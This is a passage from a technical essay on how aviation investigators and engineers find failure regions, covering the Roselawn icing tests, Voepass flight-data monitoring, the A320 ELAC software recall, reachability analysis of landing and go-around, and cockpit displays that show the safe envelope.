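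After Roselawn, ATR ran wind-tunnel, taxiing and flight tests. At Edwards Air Force Base in California, a US Air Force tanker sprayed water to create artificial freezing drizzle. The BEA called this the first programme of its kind for any aircraft. The tests reproduced the reversal and showed that air could separate from the wing behind the boots at a low angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. According to the BEA, nobody had identified this before.

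The low angle matters because a wing stalls when the angle is too steep. If the earlier incidents were ordinary stalls, a crew could stay safe by keeping the speed up. The Edwards tests showed that a crew could lose control of the ailerons at an angle well below the one where they would expect a stall, so the failure region was larger than the stall explanation implied.

This weakens the BEA's claim that describing the mechanism would have added nothing useful to the existing warnings. ATR had already told airlines that in freezing rain the autopilot might disconnect and the aircraft might roll steeply, and that firm aileron movements and the standard stall recovery would restore control. ATR had identified roughly the right weather but described the hazard as a kind of stall. The BEA has a stronger point about the crew, who had general warnings about icing and stayed in it. There is no evidence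 that a more precise warning would have made them leave. But manufacturers and regulators also use knowledge of a failure region, and they could have changed the boots or banned flight in freezing drizzle.

Each stall involved a crew error that seemed to explain it, which gave investigators a reason to stop looking for other causes. But when several crews make similar errors in similar weather and the aircraft rolls each time, that combination of errors and weather is part of a failure region.

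The BEA defended the regulator by arguing that France had to share incident reports only if they raised technical questions about whether the aircraft was airworthy. That rule creates a similar difficulty, because somebody has to recognise that an incident is significant before the other country hears of it, and comparing incidents across countries may be the only way to recognise that.

The BEA also cited a joint review by the FAA and the DGAC, which confirmed that the ATR 42 and 72 met US and European rules. That supports the DGAC's case, but it also shows that an aircraft can comply with every rule and still have a failure region that nobody has mapped. The BEA accepted this, and its list of contributing factors includes the failure of Western authorities to make certification cover such conditions. It also argued that the danger applied to every aircraft with unpowered controls.

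In response, the FAA proposed restricting flight in icing for nearly every turboprop model. ATR extended the boots further back, and in 2014 the FAA added freezing drizzle and freezing rain to the conditions that makers of some new airliners must address. By 2024 the ATR 72's severe-icing checklist required pilots to leave the area, grip the controls firmly before disconnecting the autopilot, and wait until the aircraft was clear of ice before retracting the flaps. The last two instructions address the sequence of events at Roselawn.

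### Searching routine flight data

Modern aircraft record every flight. In flight-data monitoring, an airline downloads these records and searches them for signs of danger, so it doesn't have to wait for incident reports. CENIPA, Brazil's accident investigation centre, describes how this works for ATR aircraft in its final report on Voepass flight 2283, an ATR 72 that iced up, stalled and crashed in August 2024, killing all 62 people on board.

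An ATR aircraft records about 180 quantities. A typical programme uses about 100 of them and has rules, or triggers, for some 130 kinds of event, such as excessive speed below 500 feet on the approach. Under Brazilian guidance, the software then sorts events by severity. A Class 1 event is an early warning that needs no immediate correction. In a Class 2 event, a quantity has nearly reached a limit or slightly exceeded it. In a Class 3 event, the flight broke a limit set by the manufacturer or the airline and may have been at risk. A specialist reviews the events and decides what to do about them.

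Fixed limits are easy to understand and mean the same thing on every flight. They miss anything nobody has written a trigger for, and a trigger can fail when it depends on another system. In September 2023, the Voepass aircraft that later crashed lost about 20 knots in two minutes while cruising on flight 2242. Its drag was 40% above normal, which is consistent with ice on the wings. The ice detector registered nothing. The ice protection was off, and the aircraft's performance monitor gives alerts only when part of that protection is on, so it gave none. An analyst searching for ice detections or performance alerts would have missed the flight.

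The alternative is to search for unusual patterns without deciding in advance what a bad flight looks like. One simple method compares each flight with others at the same weight, altitude and temperature. Suppose z₁ is how far the engine power is from the fleet average, in standard deviations, z₂ is the same for speed, and ρ is the correlation between them. A measure of how unusual the combination is, the squared Mahalanobis distance, is

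D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

More power normally means more speed, so this example uses ρ = 0.9. A flight with power and speed both 1.5 standard deviations above average has a D² of about 2.4, which is ordinary. If power is 1.5 standard deviations above average but speed is 1.5 below, D² is 45. Fewer than one flight in a billion would score that high if the data follow a normal distribution. A fixed limit of two standard deviations on each quantity would pass both flights, even though the second is using extra power to fly more slowly, as an aircraft carrying ice would.

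A search for unusual flights finds many that are harmless. If it picks out the oddest 1% of 120,000 flights, somebody has to examine 1,200. It can also miss a danger that has become common. CENIPA found that 394 of the 1,206 flights it examined from the Voepass aircraft, about a third, had a serious deviation from a stable approach below 500 feet. A program that learned what was normal from that aircraft alone would treat many of these approaches as normal. An airline therefore needs fixed limits for known dangers, pattern searches for unknown ones, and data from other airlines to check its own idea of normal.

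### What the Voepass fleet had recorded

CENIPA's investigators made that comparison after the crash. They started with the 1,206 flights and found enough icing and low-speed events to extend the search to the airline's whole ATR fleet, which made 15,365 flights between August 2023 and August 2024. They then applied the same triggers to flights by five other operators of the same model. The resulting database held more than 120,000 flights.

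For each airline, they counted flights with at least one alert from ATR's performance monitor, which compares the aircraft's performance with what it should achieve. The Voepass figures were:

| Most serious alert on the flight | Share of flights | Approximate number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise speed low | 8.5% | 1,310 |
| Degraded performance | 1.8% | 280 |
| Increase speed | 0.6% | 90 |
| Any of these | 10.9% | 1,674 |

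The first three shares add up to exactly 10.9%, although some flights set off all three alerts. CENIPA therefore seems to have counted each flight once, presumably under its most serious alert. On average, between four and five Voepass flights a day had at least one alert, and Voepass had the highest share of such flights of any operator in the comparison.

The higher rate does not prove that Voepass maintained its aircraft worse than the others, because an airline whose routes cross more icing weather will have more alerts. The investigators also chose their triggers after the crash, when they knew what to look for. Most of the flights had only the mildest alert, typically with the aircraft flying 5 to 10 knots below its expected speed. But the count leaves out flights like 2242, where the monitor was inactive, so the number of flights with degraded performance may be higher.

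Individual flights show how small the margins could become. CENIPA describes four by other aircraft in the fleet and gives their speeds in knots:

| Expected cruise speed | Lowest speed reached | Minimum manoeuvring speed in icing | Margin | De-icing of wings and tail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 195 | 170 | 160 | +10 | fault |
| 204 | 163 | 162 | +1 | no fault recorded |
| 190 | 160 | 156 | +4 | several faults |
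| 198 | 157 | 162 | −5 | no fault recorded |

The two flights with the smallest margins had no recorded de-icing fault, so an airline that investigated only de-icing faults would have missed the flight that fell below the minimum speed. On all four flights, the speed recovered only when the aircraft descended. Four flights is a small sample, but it suggests where the failure region lies and that descending is a way out of it.

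### Why nobody used the data

Voepass had a manual and software for flight-data monitoring, but CENIPA found the data stored on a computer and no evidence that anyone was analysing it systematically. The airline did not rank loss of performance from ice as Class 3, its category for unacceptable risk, so such events did not get urgent attention. Yet the guidance puts any flight that breaks a manufacturer's operating limit in Class 3, which seems to include a flight five knots below the minimum speed for icing. The investigators found no structured response to these events and no considered decision to accept the risk.

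Other evidence was missing or held elsewhere. The de-icing system gave fault warnings on all three flights before the accident, but no pilot entered them in the aircraft's technical log, which maintenance staff used to schedule repairs. CENIPA concluded that crews avoided recording faults because they did not want the aircraft out of service for long. Some of the night maintenance team heard about the fault from the pilots, but the overnight inspection did not include a test of whether the system worked.

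Brazil's regulator had its own evidence. According to ICAO's *Ten Reflections for Civil Aviation Authorities Based on the Final Report* (2026), a review by the United Nations aviation agency, the regulator issued ten notices about the airline's de-icing systems between 2022 and 2024. It also found that when the time allowed for a repair ran out, staff would test the system and declare it working without repairing it. The fault then returned on a later flight, and the repair period started again. An analyst who compared these notices with the flight data would have had two independent signs of trouble with the same system.

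The rules did not require anyone to do so. Flight-data monitoring was compulsory only for aircraft above 27,000 kilograms, and this ATR's maximum take-off weight was 22,800 kilograms. Voepass had volunteered to run a programme, and the regulator had accepted its manual. A general audit in April 2024 gave the airline's safety management a score of 0.71 out of 1, compared with an industry average of 0.78. That gap was little indication of how often its aircraft were losing speed in ice. In 2025 Brazil lowered the weight threshold to 15,000 kilograms, which covers the country's entire ATR fleet. The new rule ensures that the data exist, but someone with the authority to act must still examine them.

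The delay also affected the pilots. ICAO reports that investigators concluded that frequent alerts with no apparent consequences had made the pilots complacent. If an airline leaves a cluster of events unexplained, its crews can therefore come to take the alerts less seriously, even when the next event is worse.

### A region introduced by a software update

Airbus had to decide what to do about its A320 family after one short incident, whereas Voepass had more than a thousand flights to learn from. On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark, in clear and smooth air, when its nose dropped. According to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that republishes US accident records, the aircraft lost about 100 feet and 22 of the 124 people on board had minor injuries. The autopilot corrected the movement after four or five seconds, according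 to the preliminary account in BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*.

The suspected components were the elevator-aileron computers, or ELACs, which move the surfaces that control pitch and roll. The aircraft has two, and the pitch-down probably happened during a switchover between them, according to the BEA notice. JetBlue's technicians used the flight recorder data to trace the fault to the second computer and replaced it, according to a JetBlue report quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*.

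On 28 November, Airbus told airlines in *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) that one type of ELAC was vulnerable to solar flares when running software version L104. In the worst case, the elevator could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Earlier versions of the software were not affected. Airlines had to return to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight, which Airbus estimated at three working hours. The European regulator, EASA, made this compulsory the same day. The US regulator also made it compulsory (FAA, 2026). According to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue*, the order covered around 6,000 aircraft.

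The suspected mechanism is a single event upset. Daniels, writing for the Safety-Critical Systems Club, explains that one high-energy particle can change a 0 to a 1, or the reverse, in a computer's memory or processor. Designers expect this and build in protection. A contributor to the online discussion *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* describes a system that kept three copies of critical data so that if one changed, the computer could restore it from the other two.

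If that explanation is right, the failure region combined a software version with a particle strike in the wrong place. Test pilots could fly L104 for years without meeting that combination, and nothing on the display would change before the nose dropped. Engineers can look for such regions on the ground by changing bits in memory while the software runs, and they need to do this again after each update. Airbus's list of modifications describes L104 as supporting its Safety Beyond Standard programme, so a change meant to improve safety can also create a failure region.

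The pitch-down is certain, but the evidence for its cause becomes weaker at each step. JetBlue blamed the second ELAC, but EASA's *Flight Controls* (2026), the directive that replaced the emergency order in July 2026, still calls a malfunction of the computer only a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation. A separate EASA notice attributes the problem to "a susceptibility introduced by a software update" and says it appeared on the JetBlue flight. The claim that a particle changed a bit on that flight is inferred from the vulnerability Airbus found afterwards. In Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?*, the space physicist Matthew Owens says nobody yet knows whether this happened.

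The source of any such particle is even less certain. AeroMorning quotes Airbus's public statement about "intense solar radiation", but *Single event upset*, from the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC, notes that no solar proton storm was under way in late October. Most of the experts it cites think a cosmic ray from outside the solar system is more likely.

Airbus and the regulators did not need to settle these questions before acting. The worst case was the loss of an aircraft, the suspect software was easy to identify, and the previous version, L103+, was available and quick to install. Returning to it removes the vulnerability whether the particles come from the Sun or from further away. If something else caused the pitch-down, the danger remains. A similar event on an aircraft running L103+ would be strong evidence that the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

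### From a cluster of incidents to a decision

The following procedure suits any fleet of similar systems that keeps records:

1. Group the incidents by what the system did, such as "lost speed in cruise" or "rolled without a command". Leave causes and blame until later, because an early label such as "stall" or "crew error" can split a cluster into cases that seem unrelated. Include maintenance records and reports from other operators.

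2. Count the uneventful runs in the same conditions. Suppose a fleet has 40 incidents in 10,000 flights, and 30 of them happened in freezing drizzle. If 200 flights met freezing drizzle, the rate there is 15%, compared with about 0.1% on the other 9,800, so drizzle raises the risk roughly 150 times. If 7,500 flights met it, the rate is 0.4% both in drizzle and out of it, and drizzle explains nothing.

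3. Draw a provisional boundary around the conditions where the rate is high, and record how much evidence there is on the safe side. By the 3/n rule, 300 flights without an incident just outside the boundary still allow a failure rate of up to 1% there.

4. Look for a mechanism and test it, in a simulator or under controlled conditions like those at Edwards. A confirmed mechanism shows how far the region extends beyond the incidents already seen, and which other models may share it.

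5. Set a date for a decision when the cluster is first identified, and name the person who will make it. The choices are to modify the system, restrict its use, monitor a specific quantity, or accept the risk and write down why. If the worst outcome is catastrophic and the restriction is cheap and easy to reverse, impose it before step 4 is finished.

6. Keep counting after the change, using the same triggers. If incidents continue outside the boundary, redraw it. If they stop, check that people are still reporting them and that the system still meets the same conditions as often as before.

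## Checking whether the operator's display shows the boundary

Once engineers know where a system fails, they can work out its recoverable region and check whether the operator's display shows where that region ends. They can do this on paper, before anyone relies on the display. To check the display, they search for two states that look the same to the operator but call for different actions.

A traffic light provides an example small enough to work by hand. Oishi, Mitchell and colleagues (2008), in *Invariance-Preserving Abstractions of Hybrid Systems*, consider a driver approaching a junction as the light turns yellow. The yellow lasts 4 seconds and the junction is 10 metres long. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, then either brakes at 4 metres per second squared or accelerates at 2, up to a speed limit of 24 metres per second. The car must not be in the junction when the light is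 red. With these numbers, the safe distances are:

| Speed when the light changes | Braking works from | Accelerating works from | Between the two distances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 m/s | 51 m or more | 56 m or less | either works |
| 20 m/s | 80 m or more | 76 m or less | neither works |
| 24 m/s | 108 m or more | 86 m or less | neither works |

A driver who is 95 metres from the junction and travelling at 24 metres per second when the light turns yellow will run the red light whatever they do. The driver can see the junction and an accurate speed reading, but neither shows whether the car can still stop or get through in time. Oishi and colleagues describe a dashboard device that gives this information in five messages: continue driving, slow to stop, accelerate, accelerate or brake, and unsafe. Once the light is yellow, the "unsafe" message is too late to help. Advice to slow down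 while the light is still green would be more useful, because at speeds between about 2 and 18 metres per second the driver always has at least one safe option.

### A landing the pilot may have to abandon

Airline pilots face a similar choice in a go-around, when they abandon a landing and climb away. In 1994 an Airbus A330 stalled near Toulouse during a test of a go-around with a simulated engine failure, and all seven people on board died. Oishi and colleagues attribute the crash to an unexpected combination of aircraft and engine behaviour, automatic protections and confusing indications.

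In an earlier paper, Oishi, Mitchell and colleagues (2002), in *Hybrid Verification of an Interface for an Automatic Landing*, asked whether a display gives the pilot enough information to land or go around safely. They modelled a large airliner that lands itself. The pilot can order a go-around at any moment before touchdown, for example because there is debris on the runway. The aircraft then passes through a series of modes, each with its own limits:

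| Mode | What the aircraft does | Speed (m/s) | Flight path angle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flare | Slows its descent to touch down, with flaps at 30 and engines idling | 55.57 to 87.46 | −6° to 0° |
| Toga-Max | Begins the go-around, with flaps at 20 and full thrust | 63.79 to 97.74 | −6° to 0° |
| Toga-Up | Climbs with the landing gear raised | 63.79 to 97.74 | 0° to 13.3° |
| Altitude | Holds level flight at a set height | 63.79 to 97.74 | −0.7° to 0.7° |

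At touchdown, the aircraft must also descend no faster than 1.829 metres per second, to protect the landing gear, and keep its nose no more than 12.9 degrees up, so that the tail doesn't hit the runway.

The minimum speed is higher in a go-around because the pilot partly retracts the flaps, and the wing then needs more speed to hold the aircraft up. At 70 metres per second, the aircraft is within the limits for both landing and going around. At 60, it is within the limits for landing, but in a go-around it would be 3.79 metres per second too slow as soon as the flaps reached 20. A panel that displays only the mode shows "Flare" at both speeds.

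A real cockpit also has an airspeed indicator, which would read about 117 knots. The pilot would have to compare that reading with the 124-knot minimum for a flap setting not yet in use. This comparison would not be enough, because the aircraft's height and flight path also affect whether it can recover.

### Working backwards from the limits

Some states within these limits already lead to a violation, as with the car two feet from the wall. To find them, engineers compute the backward reachable set, which contains every state from which the aircraft will break a limit within a given time, whatever the autopilot does. The calculation runs backwards:

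1. Mark every state outside the limits as unsafe.
2. Go back a fraction of a second. Mark any state from which every available combination of thrust and angle of attack leads to a marked state.
3. Repeat until no new states appear or the calculation has covered the required time.
4. Treat the unmarked states as the recoverable region.

Suppose an aircraft can reduce its rate of descent by at most 0.5 metres per second each second. Starting from the touchdown limit and working backwards gives:

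| Time before touchdown | Height | Fastest descent that still allows a safe landing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 seconds | 0 m | 1.8 m/s |
| 1 second | 2.1 m | 2.3 m/s |
| 2 seconds | 4.7 m | 2.8 m/s |
| 4 seconds | 11.3 m | 3.8 m/s |

At a height of 4.7 metres, an aircraft descending at 3.5 metres per second has not broken any limit, but it will hit the runway too hard.

In the landing model, speed, flight path angle and height all affect one another, so a computer has to find the boundary. It uses a function J(x) that is positive inside the limits, zero at the edge and negative outside. Matni and Oishi (2008), in *Reachability-based abstraction for an aircraft landing under shared control*, write the equation as

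∂J/∂t + min[0, H] = 0, where H = max over u of (∂J/∂x) · f(x, u).

Here u is the control input, f(x, u) is how fast the state changes under that input, and H is the rate at which J changes when the autopilot chooses the best input. The computer starts with the original limits and solves the equation backwards in time. Where even the best input makes J fall, H is negative and the boundary moves inwards. Elsewhere the minimum is zero and the boundary does not move. Because the boundary never moves outwards, an aircraft that leaves the limits and returns still counts as having failed.

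### Where the pilot can do either

Oishi and colleagues ran this calculation separately for landing and for going around. The two safe regions overlap, and in the overlap the aircraft can safely do either. In some other states, it can land safely but cannot safely go around. Nobody can forbid those states, because an aircraft has to pass through them to land. The crew therefore need to know when they can no longer safely go around.

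The size of the overlap depends on the procedure as well as the aircraft. In the 2002 model, the pilot moved the flaps at the same moment as ordering the go-around. In practice the pilot can wait, and when Oishi and colleagues included that choice in 2008, the safe region became considerably larger. The aircraft could gain speed with its flaps still at 30 and retract them afterwards. At full thrust, the modelled aircraft gains about 3.6 metres per second every second, before drag, so at 60 metres per second it could make up the shortfall in a second or two. The model leaves out the several seconds a real engine takes to reach full thrust from idle. Even so, the analysis suggests that adding thrust before moving the flaps would be an easy improvement.

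### Comparing the machine with its display

To compare the safe regions with a display, Oishi and colleagues used a method developed by Asaf Degani of NASA and Michael Heymann of the Technion in Israel. An engineer draws one diagram of the machine's states and the events that move it between them, and another of the display's indications and how they change. The engineer then assigns each machine state to a class that matters to the operator, such as "safe" or "unsafe", and follows both diagrams together, event by event.

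The comparison can reveal three faults. Suppose the panel for the fouled tank has an AUTO lamp, a MANUAL lamp and a RESET button:

- An error state occurs when the machine and the display end up in different classes. After ten minutes the cooling valve is fully open and the controller can no longer hold the temperature, but the AUTO lamp still indicates that it can.
- A blocking state occurs when the machine makes a change that the display's diagram does not allow. If the thermometer fails, the controller hands over to the operator, but the MANUAL lamp lights only when the operator presses a button.
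- An augmented state occurs when the display indicates a change that the machine cannot make. The panel offers RESET as a way back to normal control, but the controller ignores the button while the valve is fully open.

By these definitions, the panel that shows only "Flare" has an error state. If the pilot orders a go-around at 60 metres per second and retracts the flaps at once, the machine enters an unsafe state while the panel shows an ordinary go-around. Splitting "Flare" into "Flare, go-around available" and "Flare, go-around unavailable" would remove the error state.

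The fuller 2008 model produced a diagram with 111 states, far too many to show a pilot. Oishi and colleagues merged states that the pilot could treat alike and proposed a display that recommends actions and crosses out unsafe ones. Heymann and Degani had already proposed a formal procedure for generating displays and user manuals in *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*. Oishi and colleagues also report that tests in an airliner simulator confirmed problems the method had predicted, but this is weak support because they give no figures.

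### A hidden condition in a real autopilot

Better evidence comes from *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction*, in which Degani and Heymann studied how an autopilot already in airline service levels off after a climb. As the aircraft nears the selected altitude, the autopilot switches by itself into a mode called Capture and begins to reduce the rate of climb. The altitude at which it switches varies between climbs.

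In their example, an aircraft is climbing to 9,000 feet and enters Capture mode at 7,000. At 8,500 feet, air traffic control tells the crew to descend. If the pilot selects 8,000 feet, the aircraft descends and levels off there. If the pilot selects 6,000 feet, the aircraft abandons the capture and keeps climbing indefinitely. The outcome depends on whether the new altitude is above or below the one where Capture began. The display never shows that altitude, so a pilot could learn it only by reading the altimeter at the moment the mode changed.

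This happened to a crew climbing through 26,500 feet towards 27,000 when a controller cleared them down to 24,000. The first officer selected the new altitude, but the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute. There was no warning, and neither pilot noticed until the controller asked for their altitude, when they were at 28,500 feet.

The pilots' manual and training did not mention the condition. Explaining it would not have been enough, because the pilots would still have lacked the number they needed to apply it. Degani and Heymann suggest displaying either the number or simply whether the aircraft will level off. The second option is better because it spares the pilot a calculation. They also mention redesigning the autopilot, which would remove the problem.

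### When the pilot and the autopilot both have control

In the landing study, the pilot only chose modes and the autopilot flew the aircraft. Matni and Oishi extended the method to cases where both control the aircraft together, as they did before an Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya in 1994. The crew were landing by hand when they accidentally triggered an automatic go-around. They pushed the nose down with the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail, while the automation tilted the whole horizontal tail to raise the nose. When the crew gave up on landing and tried to climb, the elevators and the tail both pushed the nose up, and the aircraft climbed too steeply and stalled.

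Nobody can prove what a pilot will do, so Matni and Oishi repeat the calculation with different assumptions about the pilot's inputs. A state is safe if the aircraft stays within its limits even when the pilot steers towards them with up to a quarter of the available command. It is marginally safe if the aircraft stays within its limits when the pilot does nothing, and recoverably safe if the pilot can keep the aircraft within its limits by making the right inputs. A display that used only the first definition would give warnings during ordinary flying. If it used only the third, it would show the aircraft as safe even when only perfect flying could keep it within its limits.

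In one model of the accident, the automation can trim the aircraft for a 10-degree climb, and the pilot can then command up to 13.3 degrees more. Each input is within its own limits, but the two together can be unsafe. The model uses flight data from a different airliner, the DC-8, so it can be used to explain how the conflict can arise but not to reconstruct the accident exactly.

### What an operator can work out from the readings

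An operator can infer some quantities from others, so a display need not show them all. For example, someone who watches a car's position change can judge its speed. *Trust-Based User-Interface Design for Human-Automation Systems* (Vinod, Thorpe and colleagues, 2020) defines a user information index, which counts the independent quantities an operator could reconstruct and predict from a set of readings.

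The calculation starts with a linear model, dx/dt = Ax + Bu. For each reading s, list s, sA, sA² and so on, which correspond to the reading, its rate of change, and the rate at which that changes. Stop when the next rate of change would depend directly on the control input. Put the lists for all the displayed readings into one matrix, and its rank, meaning its number of independent rows, is the index Γ. A set of readings S is sufficient for a task if

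Γ(S) = Γ(S together with the readings that define the task).

If the two sides are equal, the task readings would add nothing that the operator could not already work out.

Vinod and colleagues use the example of a robot that moves along a line and must stay above a minimum speed. It also carries a camera that turns independently. The operator might see any of four readings:

| Readings displayed | Index | Index with speed added | Sufficient? |
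| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Speed | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Acceleration | 1 | 2 | No |
| Camera heading | 1 | 3 | No |
| Acceleration and heading | 2 | 3 | No |

Position is sufficient because its rate of change is speed. Acceleration is insufficient because calculating speed from it also requires the starting speed. The other ten combinations of readings are sufficient. Vinod and colleagues then look for the smallest sufficient set, and require a higher index when the operator trusts the automation less. At the lowest level of trust, the index must be 4, and the smallest set is position and heading.

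The result depends heavily on how the engineer defines the task. If the task is to keep the tank's temperature below 80°C, a panel that shows only temperature passes. The valve acts directly on the rate at which the temperature changes, so the list of variables the panel must show includes temperature but not fouling. If the task is to keep the fouling within the valve's spare capacity, the same panel fails. The task should therefore describe the edge of the recoverable region, which engineers have to calculate first.

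The index can also overestimate what operators know. Suppose a position reading is accurate to within a metre and updates once a second. A speed worked out from two readings could be wrong by up to 2 metres per second, and an acceleration from three could be wrong by up to 4 metres per second squared. The index treats both as fully known. The method also assumes that the automation works correctly, and it allows fewer readings for operators who trust the automation more. Vinod and colleagues say they focus on low trust, which leaves out the complacent supervisors Norman worried about.

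### Drawing the boundary on the display

Another approach is to compute the boundary during the flight and draw it on the instruments. In *Piloted Simulator Evaluation of Maneuvering Envelope Information for Situational Awareness*, Lombaerts, Schuet and colleagues built such a display for a simulated airliner about the size of a Boeing 757. The software uses sensor readings to estimate how the aircraft is currently responding to the air. From these estimates it calculates the speeds and flight path angles at which the aircraft can fly steadily, and then the wider region from which it can return to steady flight.

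The pilot sees the results as coloured bands beside the usual scales for airspeed, vertical speed and bank angle. A red band on the vertical speed scale, for example, marks rates of climb or descent from which the aircraft could not return to steady flight within five seconds. Existing displays take their speed limits from stored tables, which do not account for ice or damage.

Ice can greatly reduce how far an aircraft can bank before it stalls. When an aircraft banks, part of its lift pulls it sideways, so it needs more total lift to stay up. At 161 knots, the simulated aircraft could bank 45 degrees before stalling, which means its wings could produce 1.41 times its weight in lift. If ice took away a fifth of that lift, the wings could produce only 1.13 times its weight, and the bank limit would fall to about 28 degrees while the airspeed still read 161 knots.

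Twenty airline pilots from three carriers tested the display in a full-motion simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center, working in two-person crews. They averaged 14,700 flying hours. Each had an hour's briefing and an hour for training, and the order in which crews used the old and new displays varied. Two of the four scenarios tested the envelope display:

- In the icing scenario, the anti-ice system was working but could not clear the wings. The route required the crew to slow to 210 knots in a turn and then to 170, and the aircraft could stall at either point unless they extended the flaps earlier than usual.
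- In the tail scenario, the adjustable horizontal tail had moved 8 degrees out of position and was pushing the nose up. The elevators were already using more than 14 of their 15 degrees to counter it when air traffic control ordered a go-around. The crew had to limit their speed and rate of climb to avoid running out of elevator.

Lombaerts and colleagues conclude that the new features could significantly improve pilots' awareness, but caution that the experiment cannot support strong statistical conclusions. It had only ten crews. Even if all ten had avoided stalling with the new equipment, the result would have been consistent with a true stall rate as high as 26%. The experiment also tested the envelope display together with a flight-path prediction and new alerts, so any benefit could have come from one of those instead.

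Researchers at Delft University of Technology have combined limits drawn on the pilot's display with forces on the control stick. Pilots respond to the forces immediately, but according to *Supplementing Haptic Feedback in Flight Envelope Protection Through Visual Display Indications*, they may not know the reason for them. *Supplementing haptic feedback through the visual display of flight envelope boundaries* describes a design that adds limits for speed, load, angle of attack and bank to an Airbus display, and shows the size and direction of the force. Fifteen Airbus pilots and a simulator instructor took part in the experiment. That is enough people to test whether pilots understand the symbols, but too few to measure an effect on rare accidents.

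### Where a drawn boundary can mislead

A boundary on a screen looks equally precise whether or not the model behind it is right. The NASA display allows a margin of 2 degrees below the angle at which the wing stalls, but the software treats that angle as known. Ice usually lowers the stall angle, as it did in the icing scenario. If ice lowers it by 3 degrees and nothing corrects the assumed value, the aircraft will stall before it reaches the red band. The display also would not have shown the danger at Roselawn, because its model does not include aileron reversal.

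The same error can affect automatic protection. *Design and Piloted Simulator Evaluation of Adaptive Safe Flight Envelope Protection Algorithm* (Lombaerts, Looye and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that keeps a manually flown aircraft within its limits, using an estimate of those limits that adapts to damage and configuration changes. If the estimate is wrong, the protection will act at the wrong limits. Engineers should test the estimator with faults that its model does not include. When the aircraft stops behaving as the model predicts, the display should remove the boundary or clearly mark it as unreliable.

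Computing time limits how many variables the model can include. A grid with 50 points for each variable has 125,000 points for three variables, 6.25 million for four and nearly 16 billion for six. Oishi and colleagues needed up to a day for fine grids with three variables, which is acceptable for checking a design but not for updating a display in flight. Lombaerts and colleagues needed about two seconds on a laptop because they treated the aircraft's fast rotations as instantaneous, which left only speed and flight path angle to calculate. Their boundary may therefore be wrong during a violent manoeuvre, when those rotations matter most.

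Simplifying the display for the pilot also loses information. The NASA display shows the range of safe speeds at the present flight path angle and the range of safe climb rates at the present speed. Suppose an aircraft flying level at 120 metres per second could safely accelerate to 150 or climb at 6 degrees, but not both. The two scales would show each change as safe, but a pilot who made both would leave the safe envelope. A two-dimensional chart would show that the combination is unsafe, but it would take up more room and need more attention.

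The pilot has to remember three meanings of amber on this display. On the lower part of the speed scale, it means the aircraft cannot bank a full 35 degrees, and on the upper part, it means the aircraft is too fast for the next flap setting. On the vertical speed scale, it means the aircraft cannot hold a steady speed. A pilot under pressure may remember only that amber means caution. When the operator has one decision to make, a plain indication such as "go-around unavailable" is easier to use than several coloured bands.

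Both the Degani-Heymann check and the index show only whether the information is on the display. Oishi and colleagues say they assume the operator takes in everything displayed. Norman's example of a control wheel that turned unnoticed in front of three crew members shows that this assumption is unsafe, so a display that passes these analyses still needs to be tested with people.

One way to run that test is to record pairs of simulator runs, one that stays recoverable and one that is heading for failure. Each recording stops while there is still time to act, and operators see only what the display would show, then say which run needs intervention. Someone guessing would get at least nine out of ten pairs right only about 1% of the time. The test should use pairs in which the automation is masking the fault, and operators should take it while busy with their normal work, since people who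 know they are looking for a fault will find it more easily. If operators cannot tell the runs apart and nobody can compute a trustworthy boundary, they will need an indicator that doesn't depend on a boundary.

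## Choosing indicators that reveal the approach

An indicator is useful if it changes while the operator can still act and behaves differently as the system approaches failure than it does under ordinary heavy load. Engineers can measure control effort, or the difference between the system's behavior and what a model of the healthy system predicts. They can also measure how well the system would cope with the next disturbance, as the flutter margin does for a wing.

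### Control effort on China Airlines flight 006

Both pilots of the China Airlines 747 that rolled over in 1985 had a good indicator of the trouble in front of them. The National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) uses the flight recorder to time the events. The aircraft was cruising at 41,000 feet when it met light turbulence, and its automatic systems reduced thrust and then increased it. Three engines responded, but the outer right engine stayed at low power and flamed out about a minute and a half later.

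The aircraft tended to turn and roll to the right because there was more thrust on the left than on the right. A pilot would normally correct this with the rudder, but the autopilot did not control the rudder. It could only turn the control wheel to the left, by up to 22.9 degrees, to move the ailerons and spoilers on the wings.

| Time | Control wheel | Share of the autopilot's limit | Bank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
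| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 31% | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | about 20° left | 87% | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left | 100% | 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | 22.9° left | 100% | level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 96% | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | about 20° left | 87% | 64° right |

For almost a minute and a half, the wings were close to level, leaning slightly left, away from the side the aircraft was about to fall toward. The heading changed by only about 4 degrees in nearly three minutes. The airspeed did drop, from about 250 knots to 225, and the captain concentrated on that. When he disconnected the autopilot at 10:14:50 to lower the nose faster, the aircraft was already banked at 64 degrees.

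An alert set for half the autopilot's authority would have come at about 10:12:50, nearly a minute before the autopilot reached its limit and two minutes before the captain took over. This estimate assumes that the wheel stayed at 7 degrees until the engine began to fail at 10:12:40, then turned steadily to 20 degrees by 10:13:10. An alert set for a bank of 30 degrees would have come at about 10:14:36, when the roll was already accelerating.

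Norman's account stressed how little time the crew had once the autopilot reached its limit. The National Transportation Safety Board counted from the engine's loss of thrust, more than three minutes before the crew lost control, and concluded that they had more than enough time. It blamed the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor his instruments, and named his reliance on the autopilot as a contributing cause. Yet the crew had little to prompt them to use that time. The Board also found that, apart from the airspeed, the control wheel was the only thing in the cockpit that revealed the worsening situation, and that the captain did not include it in his regular scan.

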